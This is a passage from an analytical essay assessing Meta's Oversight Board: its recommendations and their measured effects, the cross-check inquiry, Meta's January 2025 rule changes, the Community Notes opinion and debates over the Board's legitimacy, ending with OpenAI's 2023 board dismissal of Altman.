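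Refusals are a small share of Meta's answers, but the share doesn't measure their importance. Meta's refusal to suspend Hun Sen counts as one answer out of hundreds, the same as a new definition. In nine of the 16 recommendations that Meta fully completed, the Board asked it to define, clarify, explain or confirm something, to users or to its own reviewers. One was to state that the ban on forced marriage covers child marriage. Such changes can matter to the people affected, but they require little of Meta.

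### Effects that someone measured

Evelyn Douek objects that in these tallies the Board counts the changes Meta makes but doesn't measure whether they improve anyone's life. A company could rewrite 100 rules without changing how its moderators treat any post.

The Board's data team requires proof that a change took place and then, where Meta's data or public tools allow, looks for an effect on users. It has done this for only a small number of recommendations.

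One recommendation followed the Iranian protests of 2022. Protesters chanted "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei", the country's supreme leader, but which they used to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta had been removing the phrase as a threat. The Board argued that it was political speech, and in January 2023 Meta agreed to allow it in the context of the protests. The Board reports that Instagram posts containing the phrase then rose 29%. It compared the same pages, groups and accounts before and after, so the rise did not come from new accounts, but events in Iran may have caused it.

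The study of "shaheed" is better documented. The Oversight Board's data team collected 31,498 widely viewed posts from March to August 2024, before Meta relaxed its rule, and from October 2024 to April 2025, after the change. It found 19.5% more posts a day in the second period. If the periods cover whole months, they last 184 and 212 days, and the daily number rose from 31,498 ÷ (184 + 1.195 × 212), or about 72, to about 86. That is 14 more posts a day worldwide, though the sample leaves out the far larger number of posts that fewer people see.

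The team had no comparison group, and the second period was unusual. Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in late September 2024 and Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in October. Many people would have called them martyrs online under any rule. Some of those posts would have broken Meta's rules even after the change, but the news must have affected how often people used the word. The Board could have compared its use with that of other words of mourning that Meta had never restricted.

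Since early 2025, a user who breaks one of Meta's less serious rules for the first time can avoid a strike, a mark that can lead to account restrictions, by completing a short educational exercise. The idea came from the Board's first policy advisory opinion. According to figures from Meta, which the Board relied on, more than 7.8 million people opened the first-violation notice in three months, and nearly 3 million started the exercise. At least 80% of those who started finished it, so roughly 2.4 million people avoided a strike.

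This is the best supported of the measured effects, because the benefit follows directly from the feature and does not depend on a comparison over time. Judging whether the exercise taught anyone the rules would require knowing how many people broke them again. The change also serves Meta's interests, since people with unrestricted accounts post more.

The figures for AI labels are the largest, but they are the weakest evidence of effect. Over 29 days in October 2024, people viewed more than 360 million pieces of content with an AI label on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. Users clicked through for more information on 6 million of the Facebook posts (1.7%) and 13 million of the Instagram posts (3.9%). A label can inform people who never click on it. But these numbers measure how much Meta labelled, not whether the labels stopped anyone from being fooled, which is Douek's complaint.

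### The cross-check inquiry

Cross-check began as a way to avoid embarrassing mistakes. When Meta's systems flagged a post by a celebrity, politician or major business partner, the company gave it an extra review before removing it. The Board learned of the programme during Trump's case in 2021, when it asked whether his accounts had gone through the ordinary process. The Board recommended that Facebook explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and publish the programme's error rates next to those of ordinary moderation.

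Facebook published an explanation, which the Oversight Board accepted as implementation. The company did not provide the error rates, saying it was not feasible to track them. It also told the Board that cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions.

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published a very different account, based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. Cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Some were fully exempt from enforcement, while others' rule-breaking posts stayed online pending a review that might never happen. An internal review in 2019 had found that the practice was not publicly defensible.

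The Board asked Facebook to explain itself and concluded that October that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check. Facebook conceded that it should not have spoken of a small number of decisions, by which it had meant small compared with the millions it makes every day. It also asked the Board for a policy advisory opinion on the programme.

The Board did not publish its opinion until December 2022. It found that cross-check served Meta's business interests more than its human rights commitments, although Meta had told the Board that the program existed to advance those commitments. Reviews took more than five days on average, and posts usually stayed up in the meantime, when most people would see them. Meta had not tracked whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate. The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta separate users who matter for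 public debate from those who matter commercially, hide seriously harmful posts during review, and publicly mark the accounts of officials, candidates and business partners who received the extra protection.

In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations on cross-check (81%), in full or in part. It would not disclose who was in the programme. According to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*, Meta was still assessing whether to let people opt out, which would have required telling them they were enrolled. The time Meta takes to resolve a cross-check review has reportedly fallen by 96% since then. If it started from the average of five days, it is now 4.8 hours. Faster review matters a great deal for harmful posts, but it is not necessarily more accurate, and the Board had originally asked about accuracy.

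The Board's work on cross-check does better on the stakes test than most of its advice, because the programme protected people whose goodwill brings Meta money and political favour. The result on the counterfactual test is mixed. The Board asked the right questions in spring 2021 but received a misleading answer, and only a leak revealed the programme's scale. Pressure from journalists and Congress would then probably have led Meta to change something anyway, but neither would have written 32 detailed proposals or required Meta to answer each one in public.

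Secrecy about which accounts are in cross-check still causes problems. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that after Meta wrongly removed the "No Kings" account in 2026, the Board argued that Meta's safeguards against mistakes should have caught the error. If Meta had published a list of the political accounts in cross-check, the movement could have noticed it was missing before the election campaign and asked to be added. In January 2026 Meta partly agreed to a recommendation that it enrol journalists from countries with little press freedom without waiting for them to qualify by size, and that work is still in progress.

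### What Meta would have done anyway

The Board's tallies and measured effects do not show that Meta changed because of the Board, and in some cases there is good reason to doubt that it did.

Meta sometimes counts steps the law already requires as implementation of the Board's recommendations. In the Trump case, the Board recommended that Facebook publish how many profiles, pages and accounts it restricts, broken down by region and country. Meta declared this complete in its report on the second half of 2025, largely because it now includes such figures in its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those reports are mandatory and cover only the EU.

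Other improvements started before the Board gave its advice. The Oversight Board credits one of its recommendations with faster responses to Trusted Partners, the outside groups that warn Meta about dangerous content. Meta resolved 69% of their reports within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% in the second quarter of 2024, while handling four times as many reports. But Meta had 60 days to answer the recommendation and did so in February 2024, so the Board published it around December 2023, when about three-quarters of that two-year period had passed.

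AI labels are a similar case. Meta and six other companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop ways to tell users when content was AI-generated. TikTok and YouTube, which have no comparable board, introduced labels at about the same time as Meta. The Board can more plausibly take credit for a narrower change, Meta's decision to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

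Comparing Meta with its rivals could help check the Board's other claims. If TikTok and YouTube made the same change within about a year, the Board probably made little difference. Whenever it takes a case, the Board could also ask Meta what changes the company is already planning, and publish the answer with the recommendation. Meta would have some incentive to exaggerate its plans, but a written record would still be better than guessing years later.

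The strongest evidence that the Board influenced Meta's policy concerns the word "shaheed". Meta reviewed its rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a new one, so Meta continued to presume that the word praised terrorists. It removed more content because of that word than because of any other. Meta asked the Board for an opinion in 2023, received it in 2024 and adopted most of it. An outside opinion can help people inside a company who already want a change, especially when nobody wants to be blamed for a rule on terrorism. But because Meta chose to ask, the case is weak evidence that the Board could change a rule Meta's leaders wanted to keep.

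## When the company rewrites its own rules

Meta asked the Board about "shaheed" because its staff could not agree on a rule. In January 2025 the company's leaders knew what they wanted, and they changed the rules on hate speech, fact-checking and enforcement without asking the Board.

### Applying rules and making them

Meta writes its rules and also decides whether a post breaks them. A review body that judges by the company's own rules can control how Meta applies them, because it can compare each decision with the text. But it has no separate standard for judging the rules themselves. If Meta rewrites a rule, a user can lose an appeal that they would have won under the old rule over the same words. AI companies have the same power over the safety frameworks they write for themselves.

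Since 7 January 2025, for example, Meta's rules have expressly allowed users to call people mentally ill because they are gay or transgender. If Meta leaves up a reported post that does this, it has applied its rule correctly, and a panel that checked only whether Meta followed its rule would have to uphold the decision.

The Board can look beyond Meta's rules and ask whether a decision fits the company's values and human rights commitments. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict speech only through a clear rule, for a legitimate aim, and no more than necessary. The treaty binds only states, but Meta has publicly committed itself to the UN's human rights principles for business, and the Board holds it to similar tests. Meta cannot change these human rights standards, though it could withdraw its commitment.

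The standard can change the result of a case. In April 2025 the Board ruled on two Facebook posts that showed South Africa's apartheid-era flag. It found that both broke Meta's rule on hateful ideologies, which alone would have led to their removal, but a majority let them stay up because removal was not the least intrusive way to deal with the harm.

The standard helps less when a company loosens its rules. Its tests are for judging whether a restriction on speech is justified, and a company that allows more speech imposes fewer restrictions. Human rights law does require states to forbid incitement to discrimination or violence, but Oversight Board members disagree about how close the danger must be. In a ruling on two anti-migrant posts, the majority thought Meta could consider the effect of hateful posts accumulating on its platforms. A minority would have removed the posts only if they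 incited likely and imminent violence or discrimination. The Board can recommend that Meta change a rule but can't require it to.

### What Meta changed on 7 January 2025

Less than two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with Community Notes. It also relaxed its hate speech rules, which it renamed "hateful conduct", and stopped searching for many kinds of rule-breaking posts, removing them only if users reported them.

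In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, Schneider (2025) found that the new text no longer described hate speech as creating an environment of intimidation and exclusion, or mentioned the offline violence it can lead to.

Zuckerberg reportedly drove the changes with a small group of advisers, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. Carozza later told Engadget that members had been "quite critical" of the fact-checking programme, so the Board may have been sincere when it welcomed the new approach on 7 January. Members found the new hate speech rules harder to accept. Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former Danish prime minister who was then a co-chair, said that she and others were "very concerned" about what the changes meant for LGBTQ people, according to PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025).

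Dozens of civil society groups urged the Board's members to resign. Some members of Congress told Zuckerberg that the Board "is rendered toothless" when Meta refuses to follow its own principles. Carozza replied that if everyone resigned, only Meta's users would lose.

The Board could question Meta about the hate speech rules because four cases on those rules were open in January. The members delayed the cases so that they could send Meta a new round of questions. They could not do the same for fact-checking, because nobody can appeal against the closing of a programme and Meta had not asked the Board for an opinion.

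### The rulings of April 2025

On 23 April 2025 the Board published decisions on 11 posts, all of which reached it through user appeals. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* gives the outcomes.

| Subject | Posts | Meta's original decision | Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos targeting a trans woman in a bathroom and a trans athlete | 2 | Left up | Stay up (majority) |
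| South Africa's apartheid-era flag | 2 | Left up | Stay up (majority) |
| Anti-migrant posts from Poland and Germany | 2 | Left up | Remove (majority) |
| Support for the British riots of 2024 | 3 | Left up | Remove (unanimous) |
| Drag artist's use of a reclaimed slur | 1 | Removed | Overturned (summary decision) |
| Comment dehumanising people with Down syndrome | 1 | Left up | Overturned (summary decision) |

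The Board said the January changes had not affected any of these outcomes. In five of the nine full rulings, it ordered Meta to remove a post the company had left up, and The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* quotes a Meta spokesperson promising to comply. So the Board could still get hateful posts removed after the rewrite, apparently because those posts broke rules Meta had kept.

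Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board seemed to be growing more tolerant of harmful or discriminatory speech. The rulings on the two videos of trans people could support that. But Meta had decided to keep those videos up in 2024, under the earlier, stricter rules, partly because it considered them newsworthy. The Board agreed with that decision, and it sided against Meta on migrants and the riots.

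The Board was blunter about how Meta had made the changes, describing them as "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". It also complained that Meta had published nothing about whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. In *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), Reuters suggested the criticism could bring the Board into conflict with Zuckerberg.

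Of the Board's 17 recommendations, five dealt directly with the January changes. Three asked Meta to find out how the new rules could harm LGBTQ people, immigrants, and people in Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West. They also asked Meta to reduce those risks, update the Board every six months and report publicly. A fourth asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from the rules. The fifth asked it to keep comparing Community Notes with professional fact-checking, especially when false information spreads fast enough to endanger the public.

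### What Meta answered

Meta answered all 17 recommendations on 20 June 2025, within its deadline. The table shows those answers alongside the positions in the appendix to Turner's March 2026 report.

| Meta's position | 20 June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing feasibility | 12 | 9 |
| Implementing fully | 3 | 3 |
| Implementing in part | 1 | 3 |
| No further action | 1 | 2 |

By March 2026 Meta had finished work on one of the 17 recommendations. The Board had asked Meta to add a Polish word to its list of slurs, but Meta put the word in a weaker category. In June 2026 Meta's online table still listed 12 recommendations as under assessment, but it did not yet reflect changes the company had reported in March.

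In March, Meta was still assessing nine recommendations, including all five about the January changes. It had not agreed to or refused any of them.

The request about "transgenderism" shows that such delays can have little to do with "feasibility". Meta's rules allow claims of mental illness on the ground that there is "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, points out that the Board offered substitute wording, "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation". Meta could have made the edit in an afternoon. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a case page updated with its answers, Meta said that clear explanations sometimes need language that offends some people. It could have refused the change for that reason, but nine months later it was still assessing it. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board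 it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* concluded that the company seemed to have little interest in engaging with the Board's criticism.

On human rights, Meta replied that it had assessed the risks before 7 January and taken account of safeguards such as user reports. This was new to the public, since the Board had not been able to say whether any such assessment existed, but the reply did not include the assessment. User reports were also an odd safeguard to cite, because the same changes had made the removal of many posts depend on them.

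Without Meta's own figures, the public has to rely on outsiders. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The rise is alarming if the count is sound, but a comparison over time cannot separate the effect of the new rules from that of a more hostile political climate. The regular reports the Board requested might have helped to settle the question.

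Meta's only outright refusal in June 2025 affected the case of the councillor's faked video. When a post makes a hateful generalisation about a group, Meta presumes that it refers to a minority of the group unless the post says otherwise. The Board wanted Meta to reverse this presumption and remove such posts unless they clearly referred to less than half of the group. Meta refused, and its specialists later read the councillor's video as referring to a minority. The Board overturned their decision, but because Meta had kept its rule, its reviewers are presumably still free to read the next such post the same way.

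The second refusal came from the riot cases. Meta had activated its crisis protocol, a set of emergency measures, only after all three posts were online. The Board asked for fixed criteria that would trigger the protocol at once, and Meta declined because it wanted to stay flexible. Yet the protocol exists because the Board recommended it. The Board can help make rules when Meta is willing, but Meta was not willing when it made the January changes.

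### Asking the Board about Community Notes

In its April 2025 announcement, the Board offered to advise on fact-checking outside the United States. Meta's narrower request that November concerned Community Notes, which shows a user's correction only when contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2025), the company wanted to know which features of a country should count against introducing the system there, and how to weigh them. It suggested some, such as a lack of press freedom, government restrictions on the internet and low digital literacy. It did not ask whether Community Notes should replace fact-checkers abroad.

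The Board published its answer on 26 March 2026, and Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* put its length at 15,000 words. In its *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion*, the Board accepted that notes could improve online debate if the system had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. But it warned of serious risks in repressive states, in some elections and during conflicts, and worried that organised disinformation networks would abuse the system. The Board had reason to doubt the system's speed. According to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, the British think tank Demos found that Community Notes did not contain the false claims behind the 2024 riots, partly because users hardly ever saw the notes.

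The opinion ended with a single recommendation. Meta should give most weight to situations in which the notes themselves could cause harm, and stay out of countries with that risk until it had shown that it could reduce the risk. Every six months during the first expansion, Meta should send the Board its criteria and evidence of how it had applied them to each country.

Meta replied on 5 June, 71 days later, that it would implement this in part. It promised to update the Board on "any criteria we consider", said these might include a risk matrix, and wanted to discuss the form of the reports. By early September it had announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board's co-chairs responded with a public statement (Oversight Board, 2026).

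Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*, written by people who had given evidence to the Board, called the opinion a landmark. Meta did at least ask the Board before expanding Community Notes, which it had not done before its January 2025 changes. But it had asked for opinions on COVID-19 misinformation, cross-check and "shaheed" in earlier years, so the request looks more like a return to old practice than new respect for the Board.

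The question also kept the most important decision out of the Board's recommendations. VOX-Pol notes that the Board made no recommendation on whether expanding Community Notes abroad was wise. Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* reports that the opinion did raise doubts about using Community Notes as a platform's main tool against misinformation. But Meta has to answer only recommendations, and the Board's only one was about choosing countries. Better evidence of the Board's influence would be Meta leaving out a country for a reason the Board had added to the company's list.

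### Did the Board fail?

Critics can point out that Meta did not involve the Board in some of the most important changes it has made to its speech rules since the Board opened. The Board objected, but more than a year later Meta had not withdrawn any of these changes on the Board's advice, and the objections had made no visible difference to the rules.

The Board's defenders can reply that no review body stops a legislature from passing bad laws, and that courts apply those laws. British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, but the Act stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. Governments have usually changed the law after such a declaration, because ignoring one is embarrassing and the claimant can go on to the European Court of Human Rights. On this view, the Board did its job by identifying what was wrong with the new rules and making Meta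 answer in public. X, which used Community Notes before Meta did, has not promised to respond to any similar body.

The comparison fits the Board's powers well, but it makes Meta seem more accountable than it is. Judges defer to a parliament largely because voters can replace it, and Meta's users have no vote. Zuckerberg himself compared the Board to a Supreme Court, and the U.S. Supreme Court can strike down laws.

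If the Board's job is to force a public answer, the answers need substance. Meta explained why it might keep the word "transgenderism" and disclosed that it had assessed the risks of the new rules. But it mostly promised to keep considering the five recommendations about the January changes. A government that gave that reply to a court's declaration would face questions in parliament, and the claimant could take the case to Strasbourg. Nobody can appeal against Meta's reply that it is "assessing feasibility", and Meta has no deadline for finishing an assessment.

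Parliaments also debate bills in public before voting on them. Meta announced its new approach and published the new hateful conduct rules on the same day, so the Board could object only after the rules had changed.

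## Whether review builds trust without limiting power

Meta did not consult the Board before rewriting its rules in January 2025, but campaigners, journalists and members of Congress cared what the Board thought of the new rules. A review body can have this kind of standing without much power over the company.

A decision-maker has legitimacy when the public accepts that it is entitled to decide, whether or not its decisions are good. Legitimacy depends on what people believe, while constraint depends on what the company does, so either can increase without the other. Suppose a bank appoints three retired judges to hear complaints about its fees. They listen patiently and explain their rulings, and the share of customers who think the bank is fair rises from 30% to 50%. If the bank keeps charging the same fees, the judges have increased its legitimacy without constraining it.

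### How the Board won respect

Many commentators dismissed the Board when Facebook created it, and one called it a "folly". Evelyn Douek's *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* describes how quickly that changed. Newspapers came to report the Board's decisions much as they report court rulings. Westlaw and Lexis+, the main American legal databases, list them with government agency decisions. In a case against the cyber department of the state attorney's office, Israel's Supreme Court mentioned the Board as an example of the due process that Meta offers its users.

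The Board's powers grew far less over the same years, and it still could not make Meta change a rule.

Meta may also have gained less from the Board's reputation than it hoped. Douek notes that when Meta reinstated Trump in 2023, it seemed to attract no less criticism than Twitter and YouTube did for reinstating him abruptly and with little explanation. She did not measure the criticism, and Meta had not asked the Board to rule on his return.

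### Douek's argument

Douek tries to explain why the Board became respected even though, in her view, it neglected the hard questions it was created to answer. She begins by arguing that Meta and its critics could both support a more legitimate process, because Meta wanted people to accept its decisions about speech and the critics thought nobody should have so much power without answering to anyone.

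They did not agree on what the process should achieve. Noah Feldman, who first proposed the Board, wanted it to counter censorship. By that measure it did well. In all but three of the cases where it changed the outcome before July 2023, it restored a post that Meta had removed. Someone who thinks Meta leaves up too much harmful material could call the same record a failure.

When people can't agree on what a good result would be, they tend to judge a body by how it behaves. The Board looks like a court, with decisions that set out the issue, the rule, the analysis and the conclusion, as law students learn to do. Outsiders can see this immediately, but would struggle to find out whether users are better off.

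The Board also depends on both the public and Meta. If it is too gentle with Meta, the public will think it a sham, but if it demands too much, Meta can ignore it, which makes the Board look weak and easier to ignore the next time. A Board member who ran the free-speech group PEN America described the early worry that "if we play too hardball, they may shut us out entirely".

Douek concludes that the Board serves its own interests best by criticising Meta's procedures while leaving the decision to Meta, as it did with the length of Trump's suspension. In July 2022 Meta asked the Board whether it should keep removing false claims about COVID-19. The following April the Board told it to continue for the time being and to start reassessing each of the 80 claims it was removing. Douek objects that this was roughly what Meta had wanted. In a case about nudity, the Board told Meta to write clear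 criteria that respected human rights, but did not write them itself.

Douek's data end in June 2023, and the later record is mixed. The 2026 opinion on Community Notes fits her account, since the Board left Meta to work out which countries to avoid. The opinion on "shaheed" fits it poorly, because the Board gave definite advice on a contentious rule.

The members often disagree with each other, which could also explain the vague advice. On the councillor's faked video, they divided over whether and how it should have been labelled if it had not been hateful. Members who can't agree on a rule may still agree that Meta made its decision badly, so they write about procedure. The panels deliberate in private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether disagreement or fear of Meta explains the advice in a given case.

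### Courts under authoritarian rulers

Douek compares Meta's creation of the Board to authoritarian governments' use of courts. Rulers who don't need independent judges often keep some anyway, because courts make a regime look lawful, reassure investors, and take the blame for unpopular decisions. To get these benefits without giving up much power, rulers leave judges fairly free but keep matters important to the regime away from them. For example, a judge might be free to order a ministry to pay a builder's bill but have no say in the trial of an opposition leader.

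The comparison fits the Board's design well. Meta cannot punish a member for a ruling, but it has kept its advertising, its ranking of posts and the design of its products out of the Board's jurisdiction. Douek also cites the political scientist Martin Shapiro, who argued that when the public respects a court, some of that respect extends to the regime. Something similar happened in 2026. In March, Meta's Turner described the Board as a model that regulators and policymakers "are increasingly looking to". In May, Carozza announced that Meta had provided more money and praised the company's "leadership" in accepting scrutiny that other companies had not.

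The comparison is weaker in other respects. Meta cannot jail its critics, its users can leave, and it must answer to real courts, regulators and a free press. Board members who resign and denounce Meta risk nothing worse than losing a fee. The Board also can't make business more predictable, which is one of the main benefits of courts to an authoritarian ruler. Investors can learn what to expect from a court that settles thousands of commercial disputes, but advertisers and users learn very little from a few dozen rulings a year on single posts.

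Such courts don't always stay within the limits their rulers intended. Egypt's government set up a Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979, partly to reassure investors. Opposition parties and activists took their cases there, and the judges struck down election laws. The government eventually regained control of the court in the early 2000s by appointing a new chief justice from outside and adding judges. So a court can gain real power before its ruler reacts. The Board has also tried to widen its role, for instance when it refused to let Meta end a case by conceding it. Meta has some influence over who joins the Board, because the trustees it appoints can reject candidates the members recommend, but declining to fund the Board would be a simpler way to limit it.

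### What the Board's defenders say

Klonick defends the Board for giving outsiders a way to be heard. She told Platformer that getting heard at a platform had been "real black magic" for civil society groups and even governments, and had depended on knowing someone at Facebook. The Board, she said, gave them "a consolidated place to express signals and do it in a transparent way". She also found its decisions more thoughtful and rigorous than she had expected. Even so, she reluctantly gave it a C. "This really did not meet my expectations," she said, though she would still have created it.

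Carozza claims less for the rulings themselves. He told Platformer that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on single posts meant much on their own. He sees each case as "a tool for leveraging the board's influence" over wider problems. On this view, Meta has to explain itself in public, and other people can use its explanation against it.

In December 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar and her colleagues pressed Meta about election misinformation. According to Douek, lawmakers have treated the company's refusal to follow "its own Oversight Board" as a sign of failure, a criticism they could not have made without the Board.

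Campaigners have also got results through the Board that they had failed to get alone. Palestinian activists had complained since 2016 that Meta censored them. After the Board took up the issue, Meta commissioned an outside review, which found that unintentional bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. A case about Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK, led Meta to agree to tell users when it had removed their posts at a government's informal request, and to report how many such requests it received. Chu points out that civil society groups had sought this for years without success.

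These cases do well on the counterfactual test because Meta had ignored the same requests from other people. They also show that legitimacy can constrain a company. The Board cannot fine anyone, so its influence depends on Meta finding it embarrassing to refuse advice from a body that others respect. This works only while Meta cares about the embarrassment, and it apparently cared very little in January 2025.

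The public channel is also narrower than Klonick's description suggests. The Board received 9,666 comments on Trump's suspension but only 245 on all its cases in the second half of 2023. Most comments come from wealthier and English-speaking regions. Douek finds that the Board usually summarises them without explaining whether they changed anything. People with private access to Meta have kept that access. Platformer reported that in 2025 the company sidelined its policy team and let lobbyists rewrite its guidelines to please the Trump administration.

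In eNCA's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work*, digital rights campaigner Jan Penfrat says that moderation on Meta's platforms has "rather gotten worse" since the Board began. This does not show that the Board failed, because moderation might have become even worse without it. But it is a fair objection to treating the Board's growing reputation as evidence that users are better off.

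### Comparing the Board with the European bodies

Researchers have also tried to assess how much legitimacy the Board deserves, as distinct from how much it has. In 2022 Wong and Floridi listed three strengths: the Board made moderation more transparent, its recommendations influenced Meta, and it was willing to overrule the company. They also listed four weaknesses: narrow jurisdiction, limited impact, Meta's control over how far a ruling applies to other posts, and a lack of diversity among members and appellants. Most of the strengths are reasons to trust the Board, while most of the weaknesses limit its power over Meta.

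Their main example shows both. In July 2021 an Ethiopian user accused Tigrayan forces and civilians of killing, raping and looting in the Amhara region. Meta removed the post as hate speech, then restored it after the Board selected the case. The Board ordered Meta to remove it again, as an unverifiable rumour that could lead to violence during a war. This overruled Meta's considered view on a very serious matter. The Board also recommended that Meta's rules recognise the heightened danger of unverified rumours, but Meta declined because people in conflict zones need timely reports of atrocities.

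Wong and Floridi wrote that Meta could stop paying for the Board but saw no sign that it intended to. Less than four years later, Platformer reported that Meta had told Board members it might do so after 2028.

Chu compared the Board with the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies on legitimacy, a standard usually applied to governments. Input legitimacy comes from the influence affected people have over an institution, process legitimacy from how openly and fairly it works, and output legitimacy from whether it improves their lives.

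| | Oversight Board | EU dispute bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Weak: Meta created it after consulting a small fraction of its users | Stronger: elected legislators passed the law after public consultation |
| Process | Publishes its decisions and invites comments, but depends on Meta | Regulators check their independence, but they need not publish decisions or invite comments |
| Output | Unclear: the Board does not track whether its advice improves users' lives | Too early to judge |

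Chu concludes that the EU bodies have the better claim to legitimacy and that people see the Board as more legitimate than it deserves. New evidence on the Board's independence includes a report that Meta turned down Renée DiResta, a researcher who had criticised the company, as a member. Appellants must also make their case in a short form without attachments, so nearly all the other evidence the Board sees comes from Meta.

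The two models are less separate than they appear in the table. The chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe used to run the Board's administration, and three of the Centre's directors are also trustees of the Board. A former Board member co-founded User Rights, a certified body in Germany. Chu recommends that the EU bodies avoid such ties and suggests that governments could fund these bodies.

Chu ranks Appeals Centre Europe above the Oversight Board in how much it deserves to be obeyed, but Meta carries out the Board's rulings on posts far more reliably than the Centre's. Deserving to be obeyed is evidently not enough to make a company comply.

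### Does private review delay laws?

Critics' more serious charge is that bodies like the Board persuade lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary. If that were true, the Board could leave users worse off even if all its rulings were sound.

Meta has offered the Board to lawmakers as a model. According to Douek, Zuckerberg cited it in 2019 when he wrote about the rules the internet needed, and company representatives have mentioned it in congressional hearings. These references are good evidence of what Meta hoped for, but they don't show that the tactic worked.

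The closest research on the effect concerns the environment. In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary schemes, then measured how much regulation each group wanted. Fairly modest schemes reduced all three groups' support for strict rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Malhotra told Stanford GSB (2019) that companies reason that doing more than the law requires may persuade people new rules aren't worth the trouble. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that scholars had rarely asked whether private schemes change what voters want.

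If the same holds for technology, the Board should have had little effect on the demand for laws, because Meta is the only large platform that has accepted it. But Meta's services have billions of users, so people might treat Meta alone as most of the industry. Also, the experiments measured opinions, and a legislature can fail to act for many other reasons. A similar experiment could describe the Board to some legislators and not to others, then ask both groups which laws they would support.

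The legislative record is evidence against the strong version of the charge, that the Board has kept lawmakers from regulating Meta. EU institutions agreed on the Digital Services Act in April 2022, more than a year after the Board began deciding cases, and the Act applied in full from February 2024. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that require platforms to give users notice, reasons and a way to appeal. India created government-appointed appeal committees in 2022. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but it had not passed one before the Board existed either. In 2024 Douek, one of the Board's most thorough critics, wrote that it had not convinced lawmakers that they no longer needed to regulate Meta.

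She suspects a subtler effect on lawmakers. The new laws require many of the procedures that the Board recommends to Meta, such as giving reasons and allowing appeals, and lawmakers who find those reassuring might never ask whether moderation has improved. But Europe's law also makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It is unclear whether the Board inspired the procedural rules, since lawyers have long favoured reasons and appeals.

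Private review may depend on the threat of regulation more than it reduces that threat. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, uses game theory to model a company, activists and a regulator. The company regulates itself to forestall public rules if a regulator might act, but only to prevent or end a boycott if there is no regulator. The journal version adds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays, so the model gives the critics some support.

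It also predicts that a company will lose interest in self-regulation once the threat recedes, and Platformer says this happened to Meta. In Platformer's account, Zuckerberg once saw the Board as a shield against burdensome regulation, but then found that Trump would defend his interests in return for money and support in the culture war. Klonick says Zuckerberg thought the Board was both in his interest and the right thing to do, but at a time when technology companies felt more vulnerable to American regulators.

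A shield against regulation is also less useful in Europe, because the law there has already passed. The timing of the reported funding cuts fits Platformer's account, but Clegg's departure and Meta's wish to moderate less could also explain them. Meta decided in May 2026 to provide more money, which suggests that it still saw some value in the Board.

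## Who reviews AI model releases now

Meta pays the outsiders on its Oversight Board to judge its decisions about posts, but it has not given them any say over when it releases an AI model. No other leading AI developer has handed that decision to outsiders either. At each company, executives decide whether a model is ready. A committee of directors at OpenAI, a trust that elects directors at Anthropic, and councils of employees at Google DeepMind might check those executives. The OpenAI committee and the Anthropic trust have more legal power than the Oversight Board, but outsiders know much less about how these two bodies use it.

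### The board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By the time it released ChatGPT in 2022, it had a commercial arm that answered to the nonprofit's directors. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits humanity, and investors could not remove them. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, so they also had the legal power to stop a release.

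On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

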